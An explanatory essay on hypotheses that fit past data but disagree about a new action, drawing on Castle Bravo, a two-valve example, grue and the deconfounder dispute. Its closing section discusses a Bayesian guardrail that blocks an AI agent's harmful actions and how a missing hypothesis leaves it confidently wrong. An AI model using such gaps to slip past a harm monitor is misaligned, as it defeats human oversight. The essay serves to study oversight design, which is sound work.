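# Explanations that fit past data but disagree about a new action

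## When do two explanations agree about the past and disagree about an action?

Two explanations can agree with everything people have observed so far and still disagree about what will happen when someone takes an action nobody has taken before. Statisticians, philosophers and engineers have each met this problem in their own terms. It now matters in AI safety too, because some researchers want an AI system to consult many candidate explanations of the world, use them to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Such a system depends on having the right explanations. The usual tests of a statistical model check whether the model could have produced the data collected so far, so they cannot detect that the model is missing an explanation that agrees with all those data.

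### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *66 years ago*, a page from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any American nuclear test.

The usual explanation for Bravo's high yield is its fuel. Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a lithium compound, and some 60 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-7. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website, the designers expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert. But a fast neutron can split it into helium and tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, and on this account the extra tritium drove the yield up. The earlier large test, Ivy Mike in 1952, could not have exposed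 the mistake because it burned liquid deuterium. Models with inert and reactive lithium-7 would have forecast the same yield for it. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the test, records that Mike worked about as its designers envisioned and yielded 10.4 megatons. The Bravo story has become a stock example. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, cites it as a case of incomplete modelling and credits Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, but describes a different reaction, in which lithium-7 loses a neutron and becomes lithium-6.

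There was earlier evidence against the assumption that lithium-7 was inert, but it was indirect and partial, and it understated the effect. Bates and Chadwick (2024) reviewed the literature in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* and found that physicists already knew enough about how excited lithium-7 decays that they should have expected tritium from it. Frye, at Los Alamos, first reported observing the tritium in a paper that the journal had received the previous November and published on the day of the test. Frye's estimate of the reaction's size covered only one of the ways it can happen and was about a seventh of the modern value. By July 1954, a colleague working mostly from existing data had arrived at a figure close to today's.

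The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, report that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield in modern calculations, and a colleague at the rival laboratory in Livermore got similar results with separate codes. They grant that the treatment of lithium-7 in the early 1950s was very crude. But they suspect some other fault in the forecast, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that the real reason may never be known. The other tests in the series give them some support. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, which repeats the standard account, lists a device named Union whose lithium was 95 percent lithium-6. Its designers forecast 3 to 4 megatons and got 6.9. With so little lithium-7 in the fuel, something else must have been wrong with that forecast. The lithium-7 explanation fitted the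 one surprising fact that people wanted it to explain, and it circulated for most of seventy years without a calculation that could have distinguished it from other explanations.

Bravo's fallout is a better-documented case of past data misleading people about a new action. Kunkle and Ristvet recount that before Ivy Mike, nobody knew how the fallout from a multi-megaton explosion would behave, so the task force cleared its own people from the test atoll and moved the residents of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Mike then left puzzlingly little measurable contamination. Partly because of that result, planners judged that they could run the Castle tests without evacuating the nearby atolls. Bravo's fallout reached Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. At least one explanation of fallout that predicts this outcome must also have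 fit Mike's readings, because the true explanation did.

Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the unexpected yield worsened the contamination but did not cause it, because a cloud from the design yield would still have been large enough to reach Rongelap and Rongerik. The actual yield of 15 megatons was not a complete surprise, since the designers had calculated both a most probable and a maximum possible yield at the task force's request, and the result was within the maximum. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the top of the expected range at 8 megatons, but Kunkle and Ristvet's account is better supported because they cite the radiotelegram that carried the higher figure eleven days before the test. The task force planned for the maximum yield when protecting people and the most probable yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had set aircraft distances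 using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

### Two valves

A made-up case is easier to reason about than Bravo. A plant feeds a pipe through two valves, A and B. Its log records 1,000 openings, some of A alone and some of B alone, and the pipe has held every time. Nobody has opened both together. Under hypothesis S, the valves do not interact, so opening both is as safe as opening either. Under hypothesis R, opening both usually bursts the pipe, and everything else is the same as under S. Someone now proposes to open both.

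A hypothesis here is an account of how the world works that gives a probability to each possible observation and to the outcome of each action. S and R are rival hypotheses because they fit the past data equally well but predict different outcomes for the proposed action. They give the same probability to every entry in the log but very different probabilities to a burst when both valves open.

A hypothesis's prior is its probability before anyone looks at the data. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests a prior that favours short descriptions. If stating a hypothesis takes L bits, its prior is proportional to 2<sup>−L</sup>, so every additional bit halves it. R needs an extra clause about the two valves together, so it has a lower prior than S.

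The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data that actually came in. Bayes' rule combines the two. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, write it in one line:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)

Here θ stands for the hypothesis (or for the unknown quantities in a model) and y for the data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Because S and R have equal likelihoods, the log doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, though it does give the plant a good deal of information about single valves. If R's extra clause lowers its prior probability by ten bits relative to S, R starts out about a thousand times less probable than S, and it is still about a thousand times less probable after a thousand openings.

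An intervention sets a variable from outside, as when someone turns a valve by hand, whereas an observation records the value the variable takes by itself, as when someone notes that a valve has drifted open. Textbooks on causation rightly stress this difference, since two things can go together in observed data without either causing the other. But the problem remains even if the plant's log consists entirely of interventions, because the combination "A and B both open" had no chance of appearing in the log. That makes it a novel action. S still produces a forecast for the combination by applying the rule it uses for single valves, and nothing in the forecast shows that no data support it.

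Gelman and colleagues treat model checking as a separate step from inference, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses included in the model, and all of them may be poor. A common method is the posterior predictive check, in which the analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial data sets and checks whether the real one looks unusual beside them. For the plant, the analyst would simulate many logs of 1,000 single openings from a model built on S and compare, for example, the number of bursts. The real log has none and the simulated ones have none or hardly any, so the model passes, but it would pass just as well if R were true. Gelman and colleagues mention the general danger in passing, noting that a linear model may fit well at first and then fail when data arrive from new conditions.

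### How a hypothesis goes missing

If the model includes R, it at least includes R's forecast of a burst. But nobody can list every hypothesis about a chemical plant, let alone about the world, so a practical system works with a selection. It may sample hypotheses from the posterior with a trained neural network, such as a generative flow network. This kind of network builds a hypothesis piece by piece, for instance by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram of causes and effects, and it learns to produce each finished hypothesis with a probability proportional to a score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood and training has gone well, the network samples from the posterior.

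Sampling can miss R for ordinary reasons. If the available pieces only describe what each valve does alone, no sequence of steps leads to R. If the pieces do allow R but its posterior probability is low, R may not appear until more draws are taken. A hundred independent draws will miss it about 37 percent of the time if its posterior is 1 percent, and about 90 percent of the time if it is 0.1 percent.

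They do not fix a fault in training. A network of this kind learns largely from hypotheses it draws itself. Each draw gets a score, and training moves the network's probability for that hypothesis towards the score. If the network gives R almost no probability early in training, it hardly ever draws R, so R goes unscored and its probability goes uncorrected. Bengio calls this a missing mode, a mode being a hypothesis with high posterior probability, and treats it as the serious danger among the errors such a network can make. Slightly wrong probabilities for the right hypotheses show up as training error, and further training can correct them. Spurious hypotheses mostly make the system too cautious. For example, a plant loses some production if its system predicts an interaction that doesn't exist. A missing mode can make the system confidently wrong about harm, and Bengio points out that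 drawing more samples from the same network does not reveal it.

Bengio's discussion concerns hypotheses whose true posterior is high. A hypothesis like R may not be one of these under a prior that favours brevity, because its extra clause lowers its prior probability and no data ever make up the difference. Whether R counts as a mode therefore depends on the prior. The distinction matters little to the person about to open both valves, because a hypothesis that the sampler has overlooked and one that the modelling language cannot express are both missing hypotheses, and neither affects the forecast.

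### Four cases

Whether the model includes the rival is a separate question from whether the past data can distinguish the rival from S. In the story as told, the data cannot. They could if R were changed slightly, so that the fault that makes the pipe burst when both valves open also makes it leak one time in twenty when A opens alone. If that version were true, 500 openings of A would have produced about 25 leaks, so the log would help distinguish it from S. The table covers each combination of answers to the two questions, assuming in each case that the rival is true.

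| Is the rival in the model? | Can past data tell it from S? | What the plant can see before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The posterior moves from S to the rival. |
| Yes | No | Both hypotheses survive, and their forecasts for opening both valves conflict. |
| No | Yes | The real log looks unusual beside logs simulated from S, so a check of fit can raise an alarm. |
| No | No | Nothing. The model fits, and every hypothesis in it calls the action safe. |

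Only the last case gives no warning, but the warnings in the middle two are less reliable than the table suggests. When the model includes the rival and the data cannot separate it from S, anyone who looks for the conflict can find it, but it may be faint. If R is a thousand times less probable than S, the average forecast gives a burst a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and an operator who reads only the average may well go ahead. A check of fit reveals a missing rival only if it compares the right feature of the data. An analyst who counts bursts but never leaks will miss the leaking pipe.

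Those mistakes come from inattention, and a more careful analyst can correct them. More care does not help in the last case, because S and R give the same probability to every possible log of single openings. They therefore agree about bursts, leaks, the order of events and every other feature of such a log, and an analyst could not distinguish them even with a million single openings. Hypotheses like these are called observationally equivalent under the past conditions.

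### Grue

Philosophers usually trace the pure form of the problem to Nelson Goodman, who introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the past observations equally well. But the first implies that an emerald discovered after the chosen date will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

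Whether the definition of "grue" has to mention a date depends on the words one starts with. Goodman gave this answer to the objection that the date makes "grue" a contrived word. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined by then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to explain "green". This matters for priors that reward short descriptions, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The choice of language usually does little harm, because it changes the lengths by a limited amount and enough data will outweigh the change. But if two hypotheses have the same likelihood on all the data that can arrive, no data can outweigh the change, and the choice of language permanently affects the odds between them.

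Goodman's puzzle shows that agreement with past data can never be the whole reason for preferring one hypothesis to another, since somebody can always construct a rival that fits the same data. It does not show that the grue hypothesis deserves as much belief as the green one, and hardly anyone thinks it does. Goodman himself favored "green" because people have long used it in predictions that came true. The puzzle leaves open how often a rival turns up that a sensible engineer would take seriously. R is such a rival, because pipes do burst when two flows combine, and it can be stated without an invented word. R is also riskier to test than grue. Anyone can test grue by waiting for the date and looking at a new emerald, but the most direct way to test R is to open both valves, which could burst the pipe.

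## Why does a check of fit raise no alarm?

Testing R directly is so risky that the plant has good reason to learn what it can from its log first. A posterior predictive check of the log can catch many faults in a statistical model, but not the absence of R, because of how the analyst generates the simulated data.

### The steps of a check

Tran, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference*, describe the check in four steps. The analyst first chooses a discrepancy, a number T(y) that summarizes some feature of the data y. For the plant, T might be the number of bursts in the log. The analyst then computes T on the real data. Next, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model and computes T on each to get a reference distribution. Finally, the analyst checks where the real value falls in that distribution, using a plot or a tail probability.

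Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the formula for the simulated data:

p(y<sup>rep</sup> | y) = ∫ p(y<sup>rep</sup> | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

To follow it, the analyst draws a hypothesis θ from the posterior, generates a replicated data set y<sup>rep</sup> from that hypothesis, and repeats. The tail probability is

Pr(T(y<sup>rep</sup>) ≥ T(y) | y)

or the share of replicated data sets whose discrepancy is at least as large as the real one. A value close to zero means that the model would hardly ever produce data so extreme, so the analyst should look for a fault in it. A middling value means only that this feature of the data would not surprise someone who believed the model.

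The check never tests S on a double opening, because a replicated data set has "the same size and shape as the original", as Gelman and Shalizi put it. The analyst copies the schedule of openings from the real log, which contains no double opening, and simulates only what the pipe did. The one clause in which S and R differ therefore never affects the result.

Suppose a single opening bursts the pipe with probability 0.001 under both hypotheses, and the plant's record is slightly worse than before, with one burst in the 1,000 openings. The chance of at least one burst is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.63, so one burst is an ordinary result and the model passes. An engineer who did not know the burst rate and initially treated all rates as equally likely would get a tail probability of 0.75 after averaging over the posterior. R would give the same result because it has the same rate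 for single openings.

### Why no other score does better

A better discrepancy would not help, and neither would a different kind of test. The proof starts from the fact that S and R are observationally equivalent, so p(y | S) = p(y | R) for every log y that the plant could have collected under past conditions. That equality keeps their odds where the priors put them, and it also disables the predictive check. When the model contains only S and R, the integral for the replicated data becomes a weighted average:

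p(y<sup>rep</sup> | y) = p(S | y) p(y<sup>rep</sup> | S) + p(R | y) p(y<sup>rep</sup> | R) = p(y<sup>rep</sup> | S)

The second step holds because S and R give y<sup>rep</sup> the same probability and the two weights sum to 1. The analyst therefore gets the same reference distribution whatever the weights are, even if the weight on R is zero because the model lacks R.

Held-out data can't distinguish R from S either, though many practitioners trust it more than a check on the data they used for fitting. They set part of the log aside, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions for the part they set aside, but all of these records are single openings. The probability that S gives to new records y′ after seeing y is p(y, y′ | S) / p(y | S), and R gives the same numerator and denominator. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a whole model gives to the data when averaged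 over its prior, doesn't help for a similar reason: adding R to the model only adds another equal number to the average. The complexity penalty that statisticians often credit to the marginal likelihood doesn't count against R, because it falls on models that spread their probability over data sets that did not occur, and R's extra clause doesn't change the probability of any log of single openings.

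The argument applies to any test that checks a log and either raises an alarm or doesn't, including tests nobody has invented yet. The chance of an alarm is the total probability of the logs that trigger one. S and R give every log the same probability, so an alarm is as likely when R is true as when S is true. Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, say that the value of a pass depends on how likely the model was to pass if it were false. Even if R is true, a model built on S passes as often as it would if S were true, so a pass is no evidence against R.

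The equality must be exact, and it must include the priors on any unknown quantities that S and R share. If people who believed R also expected single openings to burst the pipe more often than S predicts, the log would be evidence about their version of R.

### What the missing hypothesis does to the forecast

Give S a prior probability of 0.95 and R a prior probability of 0.05. After 1,000 openings and one burst they still stand at 0.95 and 0.05. For opening both valves, S puts the probability of a burst at 0.001 and R puts it at 0.9. The averaged risk is

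0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percent. Without R in the model it is 0.1 percent. The table sets this beside the scores that an analyst could compute from the log.

| | S alone | S and R together | R alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability of at least one burst | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Natural logarithm of the probability of the whole log | −7.91 | −7.91 | −7.91 |
| Expected log score for each new single opening | −0.0079 | −0.0079 | −0.0079 |
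| Forecast risk of a burst with both valves open | 0.1% | 4.6% | 90% |

Putting R into the model multiplies the forecast risk by 46 but doesn't change any of the scores. An analyst choosing among the three models by fit would have no reason to prefer any of them.

The figure of 4.6 percent is also somewhat doubtful, because it comes almost entirely from the prior of 0.05, which nothing in the log confirmed. A prior of 0.01 on R would have given a risk of about 1 percent, and a prior of 0.2 about 18 percent. Gelman and Shalizi warn in a footnote that a model can pass every possible check and still contain quantities that are not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions together do not fix their values. They find it "somewhat dubious" to claim that a prior on such a quantity resolves the problem, and prefer to report bounds. For the two valves, the bounds run from 0.1 to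 90 percent. These bounds reflect the uncertainty, but they are too wide to help the operator decide what to do, and they too depend on somebody having thought of R.

### When the log is almost silent

Exact equivalence is an idealisation, since someone in a real plant will occasionally open the wrong valve. Suppose both valves are open by accident in one record out of 10,000. The log can now provide evidence for or against R, and the question is how fast that evidence accumulates.

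The rate depends on the divergence between the hypotheses, which is the average amount by which a single record favours the true hypothesis over its rival, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gelman and Shalizi give the general result. After n records, the posterior probability of a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) exp{−n(d(θ) − d*)}

where d(θ) is the divergence of θ from the truth per record and d* is the smallest divergence that any hypothesis in the model achieves. If S is true, d* is zero, and the expected evidence against R is simply the number of records times the divergence per record.

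When both valves are open, the divergence is 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.9) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.1), or about 2.29 nats. (A nat is a unit of evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Only one record in 10,000 has both valves open, so the average is 0.00023 nats per record, or about 0.23 nats over 1,000 records. That would lower R from 5 percent to about 4.

Outcomes are spread unevenly around the average. About nine in ten logs of 1,000 records contain no double opening, so R stays at 5 percent. If a log contains one and the pipe holds, R falls to about 0.5 percent. The plant would need about 20,000 records for the expected evidence to reach a factor of 100.

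The prospects are worse if R is true but missing from the model. The expected number of bursts in 1,000 records rises from 1.00 to 1.09, which no check on the total count could detect. Counting bursts separately for single and double openings would make a burst during a double opening stand out, because S gives it a probability of 0.001. But a log of this length has less than a 9 percent chance of containing such a burst, and if it does, the accident that the check should have prevented has already happened.

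The formula for fit weights each kind of record by how often it occurs, so rare conditions count for little even when the next decision depends on them. Gelman and Shalizi, who believe all models in social science are wrong in some respect, argue that the posterior of such a model settles on the hypotheses closest to the distribution of the data. Those hypotheses may or may not be accurate about the quantity the scientist wants to know.

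### What a check can reach in a causal model

Predictive checks can still be useful for questions about actions. Tran and colleagues extended them to causal models and explicitly stated the method's limits.

Tran and colleagues' basic case is a treatment that some people receive and others do not. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but only one can be observed. A causal model combines an assignment model, which describes who gets the treatment, with an outcome model, which describes how each person would fare with and without it. Their method assumes unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare either way. Given that assumption, they show how to check everything else in both models.

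The outcome model is the harder of the two to check because half of the potential outcomes are missing. An older practice fills the gaps with values simulated from the fitted model, which biases the check towards a pass because those values agree with the model by construction. Tran and colleagues instead use only observed outcomes, and weight each one by the inverse of the person's probability of receiving the treatment they got. They tested both methods on 10,000 simulated people with ten characteristics each, using an outcome model that wrongly left out one characteristic. The weighted check detected the error, but the check with filled-in values passed the model. On real data about pesticide in city apartments, their check rejected a standard model for counts because the numbers of trapped cockroaches varied far more than the model allowed.

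Two assumptions cannot be tested directly against data. The first concerns how a person's two potential outcomes are correlated, which no data can show because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. The second is unconfoundedness. Tran and colleagues write that direct tests of it are "theoretically not possible" and recommend other methods that can at least make it more or less plausible.

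Their weights also show what goes wrong with a novel action. If a treatment had a one-in-ten chance, each outcome observed under it gets a weight of ten, so it counts for itself and nine that are missing. If an action had no chance of occurring, its weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no observed outcome to multiply by it. The estimate for the double opening is therefore just the value filled in from the model.

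### The deconfounder

David Blei, one of Tran's co-authors, soon backed a much bolder use of predictive checks. Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed that a model that passes such a check can stand in for unmeasured common causes, a method they called the deconfounder. If it had worked as first described, passing a check of fit could have justified a forecast about an intervention.

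Their main example concerns a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Films with a certain actor may earn more because the actor draws audiences. They may also earn more because the actor is often cast in action films, which sell more tickets. Genre is then a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The standard remedy is to measure and adjust for every confounder, which requires the producer to assume that none is missing.

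Wang and Blei observed that a confounder such as genre affects the casting of many actors at once, so some actors appear together more often than they would by chance. The producer fits a factor model, which explains these patterns using a few hidden scores for each film. Given those scores, each actor's presence in a film should be independent of the others'. The producer then adjusts for the scores, as a substitute for the missing confounders, when estimating each actor's effect on revenue.

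The producer uses a predictive check to decide whether the factor model is good enough. The producer hides part of each cast, fits the model to the rest, and compares the hidden part with the model's simulations of it. The ideal result is about 0.5, and Wang and Blei accept anything above 0.1, a threshold they call subjective. They argue that a good fit rules out any missing confounder of several actors, because such a confounder would leave those actors dependent given the factor model's scores, and the model would not fit. The argument does not cover confounders that affect a single actor, which Wang and Blei assume the producer has measured. They presented the method as a "checkable approach" that needs weaker assumptions than the classical one.

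### Three hypotheses about a hospital

D'Amour (2019) showed in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* that the factor model can be exactly right and still leave the conclusion about causes undetermined. The counterexample uses linear relations and bell-shaped noise. The version below replaces the algebra with a hospital and simple numbers.

A hospital records the doses of three drugs, A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and A<sub>3</sub>, and the length of each patient's stay, Y, all measured as differences from the average. It does not record how ill the patient is. Call that U, with variance 1. Sicker patients get more of every drug, so each dose equals U plus independent noise of variance 1. The length of stay is

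Y = b(A<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub> + A<sub>3</sub>) + gU + noise

where b is the number of days that one unit of any drug adds, g is the number of days that one unit of illness adds directly, and the noise has variance s². The hospital wants to know b.

In its records, each dose has variance 2 and each pair of doses has covariance 1, whatever the values of b and g. The covariance of a dose with the length of stay is 4b + g, and the variance of the length of stay is 12b² + 6bg + g² + s². Three quite different hypotheses give the same values for these last two quantities.

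| Hypothesis | b | g | s² | Covariance of dose and stay | Variance of stay | Effect of raising all three doses by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs harm | 1 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 28 | 3 days longer |
| The drugs do nothing | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 28 | No change |
| The drugs help | −0.5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 1.5 days shorter |

With bell-shaped noise, the averages, variances and covariances determine the distribution of the data. The three hypotheses are therefore observationally equivalent, and the proof about S and R applies to them unchanged. In the factor model, each dose is illness plus noise. That is true under all three hypotheses, so the model would pass any fair check. The check of the factor model also doesn't use the length of stay.

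D'Amour derives the general case by changing the scale of the hidden variable by a factor c. Let β be the true effects, α the strength with which the hidden variable drives each cause, γ its direct effect on the outcome, σ<sub>U</sub>² its variance, and Σ<sub>AA</sub> the covariance matrix of the causes. Then the effects

β<sub>1</sub>(c) = β + Σ<sub>AA</sub><sup>−1</sup> α γ σ<sub>U</sub>² (1 − 1/c)

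fit the data exactly as well as β does, so long as the variance left over for the noise stays positive. Starting from the hypothesis that the drugs do nothing, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/c for each drug. Setting c to two thirds gives −0.5, and letting c grow without limit gives 1. D'Amour calls the set of effects that the data cannot tell apart the ignorance region. In the paper's own numerical illustration it contains effects with the wrong sign and effects almost twice the true size.

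D'Amour also gives an example with six yes-or-no causes, where the causes determine the factor model uniquely. This addresses a defender of the deconfounder who could object that a linear model with bell-shaped noise is a special case, because the scale of its hidden variable is never fixed. Even in the new example, explanations that fit the data equally well disagree about the effect of an action. To see why, suppose that 30 percent of all patients have a hidden condition, that half of the patients on a certain combination of drugs have it, and that half of the patients on that combination recover. The patients who recover might be all those with the condition or all those without it, and we can't tell which from the records. Giving the combination to everyone would cure 30 percent of patients in the first case and 70 percent in the second.

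Analysts routinely add a weak penalty to the fitting procedure to keep estimates stable. In D'Amour's simulation of 15,000 records from the six-cause example, such a penalty could move the estimated effect anywhere in the ignorance region. The penalty had little influence once the data included two proxy variables, which are extra measurements that depend on the hidden condition and meet certain other requirements.

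D'Amour proves a general theorem from these cases. If the hidden variable makes a difference to the effect of an intervention, that effect is not identified unless the analyst restricts the form of the link between the causes, the hidden variable and the outcome. The proof considers how well the doses reveal a patient's illness. If they reveal it only roughly, the link between illness and length of stay remains undetermined, as in the table. If they reveal it perfectly, mildly ill patients never receive the doses of severely ill ones, so the records cannot show what those doses would do to them. Giving those doses to a mildly ill patient is a novel action in the same sense as the double opening.

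D'Amour's *Comment* (2019) on Wang and Blei's article locates the failure more exactly. A full model of the hospital has three factors: the distribution of the recorded data, the factor model that ties the hidden variable to the causes, and the remaining dependence between the hidden variable and the outcome once the causes are known. Good fit constrains the first, and the assumption about single-cause confounders constrains the second. Nothing in the method constrains the remaining dependence, and the causal conclusion changes with it.

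### The comments and the reply

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) objected to the premise in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, which appeared in the same journal as D'Amour's comment. Ignorability, or the absence of unmeasured confounding, is compatible with every possible distribution of observed data, so the observed data alone cannot be evidence for it. They also pointed out that causes often affect one another, as when a doctor prescribes one drug to treat the side effects of another. A substitute confounder that makes the two drugs independent then has to capture part of the first drug's effect, and adjusting for it biases the estimate.

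Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, were more favorable to the idea but reached a similar conclusion. The substitute confounder is computed from the causes, so a given cast always has the same score. But to estimate what that cast would earn, the method has to average over films with every score, including scores that never occur with that cast. Wang and Blei dealt with this by restricting the form of the factor model and the outcome model. Imai and Jiang consider these restrictions severe enough to limit the method's practical use.

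Wang and Blei replied to Ogburn and colleagues in the same year and denied any foundational errors. They said their theorems apply only when the causes "pinpoint" the substitute confounder, meaning that its value follows exactly from theirs. This happens in the limit of infinitely many causes and a hidden variable of fixed size. A pinpointed substitute cannot contain the harmful variables that the critics described. Wang and Blei agreed that the method should not be used on causes that affect one another, and they listed rigorous checks on the substitute confounder as future research. They also accepted that pinpointing makes the shared confounders effectively observed, and called this the basis of the method.

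That reply is sound, but it gives up the most attractive part of the proposal. A producer with a finite list of actors has no pinpointed substitute, even with a passing score on the predictive check.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen then reduced their objection to a short example in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Suppose there are two causes, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and a potential outcome W that equals 1 exactly when the causes differ. The causes are independent of each other, and neither alone gives any information about W, so every condition that involves only one cause at a time holds. But the two together determine W. Wang and Blei had assumed independence for each cause separately and drawn a conclusion about all of them jointly. The same mistake is easy to make with the valve log, because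 it can contain any amount of information about A and B separately while containing none about the pair.

In response, Wang and Blei (2020) restated the assumptions in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*. They wrote that the deconfounder is not a turnkey solution, that it relies on uncheckable assumptions, and that researchers still need to try to measure confounders. Ogburn and colleagues answered in an update that the new assumptions are enough to control for confounding, and that this was never controversial. But they argued that the new assumptions break the original theorems. Those theorems refer to the expected outcome for given causes and a given value of the substitute confounder. If the substitute is a fixed function of the causes, most such pairs are contradictory, just as A cannot be 1 while A² is 10.

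### Where the dispute ended

The theoretical exchange left open whether the deconfounder might still help in practice. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) tested this in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* and found no consistent benefit. They also proved that the factor model is unnecessary under the deconfounder's own assumptions. If every confounder strongly affects an unlimited number of causes, an ordinary regression of the outcome on all the causes also approaches the right answer, without adjusting for anything hidden. With a finite number of causes, the deconfounder stays biased in a broad range of cases.

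The hospital example shows how much the assumption helps. Suppose the drugs do nothing. An ordinary regression on three drugs still gives an estimated effect of a full day per unit. With 100 drugs whose doses all depend on illness as strongly, the error for any one drug shrinks to 0.04 days. But the forecast for raising all 100 doses together is still wrong by almost four days, because the patients with high doses of every drug are the very ill ones. And if each drug's dose depends less on illness as the hospital adds drugs to the analysis, even the error for a single drug can stay large relative to its true effect, as D'Amour had shown.

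Grimmer and colleagues also repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, and neither the deconfounder nor ordinary regression reliably outperformed the other. In one design, about smoking, they changed only the random seed used to fit the factor model. The error of one of Wang and Blei's preferred versions of the deconfounder ranged from 12 percent below that of ordinary regression to about 30 percent above it. In a separate test, they found that the predictive check did not reliably indicate when the deconfounder would do well. One reason is that an analyst can adjust for the same factor model in several ways that give quite different estimates, and the check gives them all the same score.

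The best-known result came from Wang and Blei's data on 901 actors in 2,828 films. When Grimmer and colleagues recomputed the estimates from Wang and Blei's model, the most valuable actor was Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, who appears for about 200 seconds in total in films based mainly on his own Marvel comics. By these estimates, his cameos multiplied a film's revenue by more than nine and brought in $15.5 billion. When Grimmer and colleagues refitted the factor model, Courteney Cox and Tom Cruise took the top places. Adjusting for the film's budget instead gave more believable figures and removed Lee from the top five. A film's budget affects the hiring of many actors, so it is the kind of confounder that the method should have captured without anyone measuring it.

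The critics were right about the broad claim. A factor model that passes a predictive check does not justify a causal conclusion, and the surviving versions of the theory get their conclusions from assumptions that the check does not test. The idea is still in use. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025), a paper on causes that spill over between neighbouring places, describes the method as restoring a single answer where unmeasured confounding would otherwise leave a range. Other recent work is more open about the extra assumptions needed. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (2025) reviews results that identify the effects of many treatments, and each requires an additional assumption, such as a particular form for the outcome model or that most of the treatments have no effect. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*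 (2026) requires at least three treatments that are independent given the confounder, and assumptions about the model's form. In the hospital, assuming that most drugs have no effect would select the hypothesis that none of them does anything. The hospital's records would fit that hypothesis perfectly even if the drugs were lengthening every patient's stay.

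## What does a missing rival do to a guardrail that estimates harm?

A doctor at the hospital could still doubt a hypothesis that fits the records, but an AI guardrail can estimate the risk of harm only from the hypotheses it contains. It blocks an action when that estimate is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how cautious the estimate must be when nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

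Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee. All the members have theories that fit the available data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' forecasts of harm, the majority can outvote the correct member. If it adopts the highest forecast instead, its figure cannot be lower than the correct member's. Real hypotheses differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to decide which pessimistic hypotheses to take into account. With or without that step, the method relies on the correct theory being among those considered.

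### Data from a fixed source

The simpler of their two results applies when the records are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. As before, θ is a hypothesis and y is the records. The true hypothesis is θ*, and h(θ) is the probability of harm that θ gives to the proposed action. The theorem assumes that the model contains a countable set of hypotheses, that θ* is one of them and has a prior above zero, and that no two hypotheses give the same distribution over observations. The posterior probability of θ* then approaches 1 as records accumulate.

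The guardrail looks for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic. It picks the θ with the largest value of p(θ | y) h(θ), which can be called θ′. After enough records,

h(θ*) ≤ h(θ′)

so an action that looks safe under θ′ is at least as safe in reality. The proof is short. Once the truth has a higher posterior than any other hypothesis,

p(θ* | y) h(θ′) ≥ p(θ′ | y) h(θ′) ≥ p(θ* | y) h(θ*)

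The first step holds because θ* is at least as probable as θ′, and the second because θ′ has the largest product. Dividing by p(θ* | y) gives the bound. The theorem does not give the number of records needed, which depends on how quickly the evidence separates the truth from its competitors. For S and R, the log of single openings provides no such evidence.

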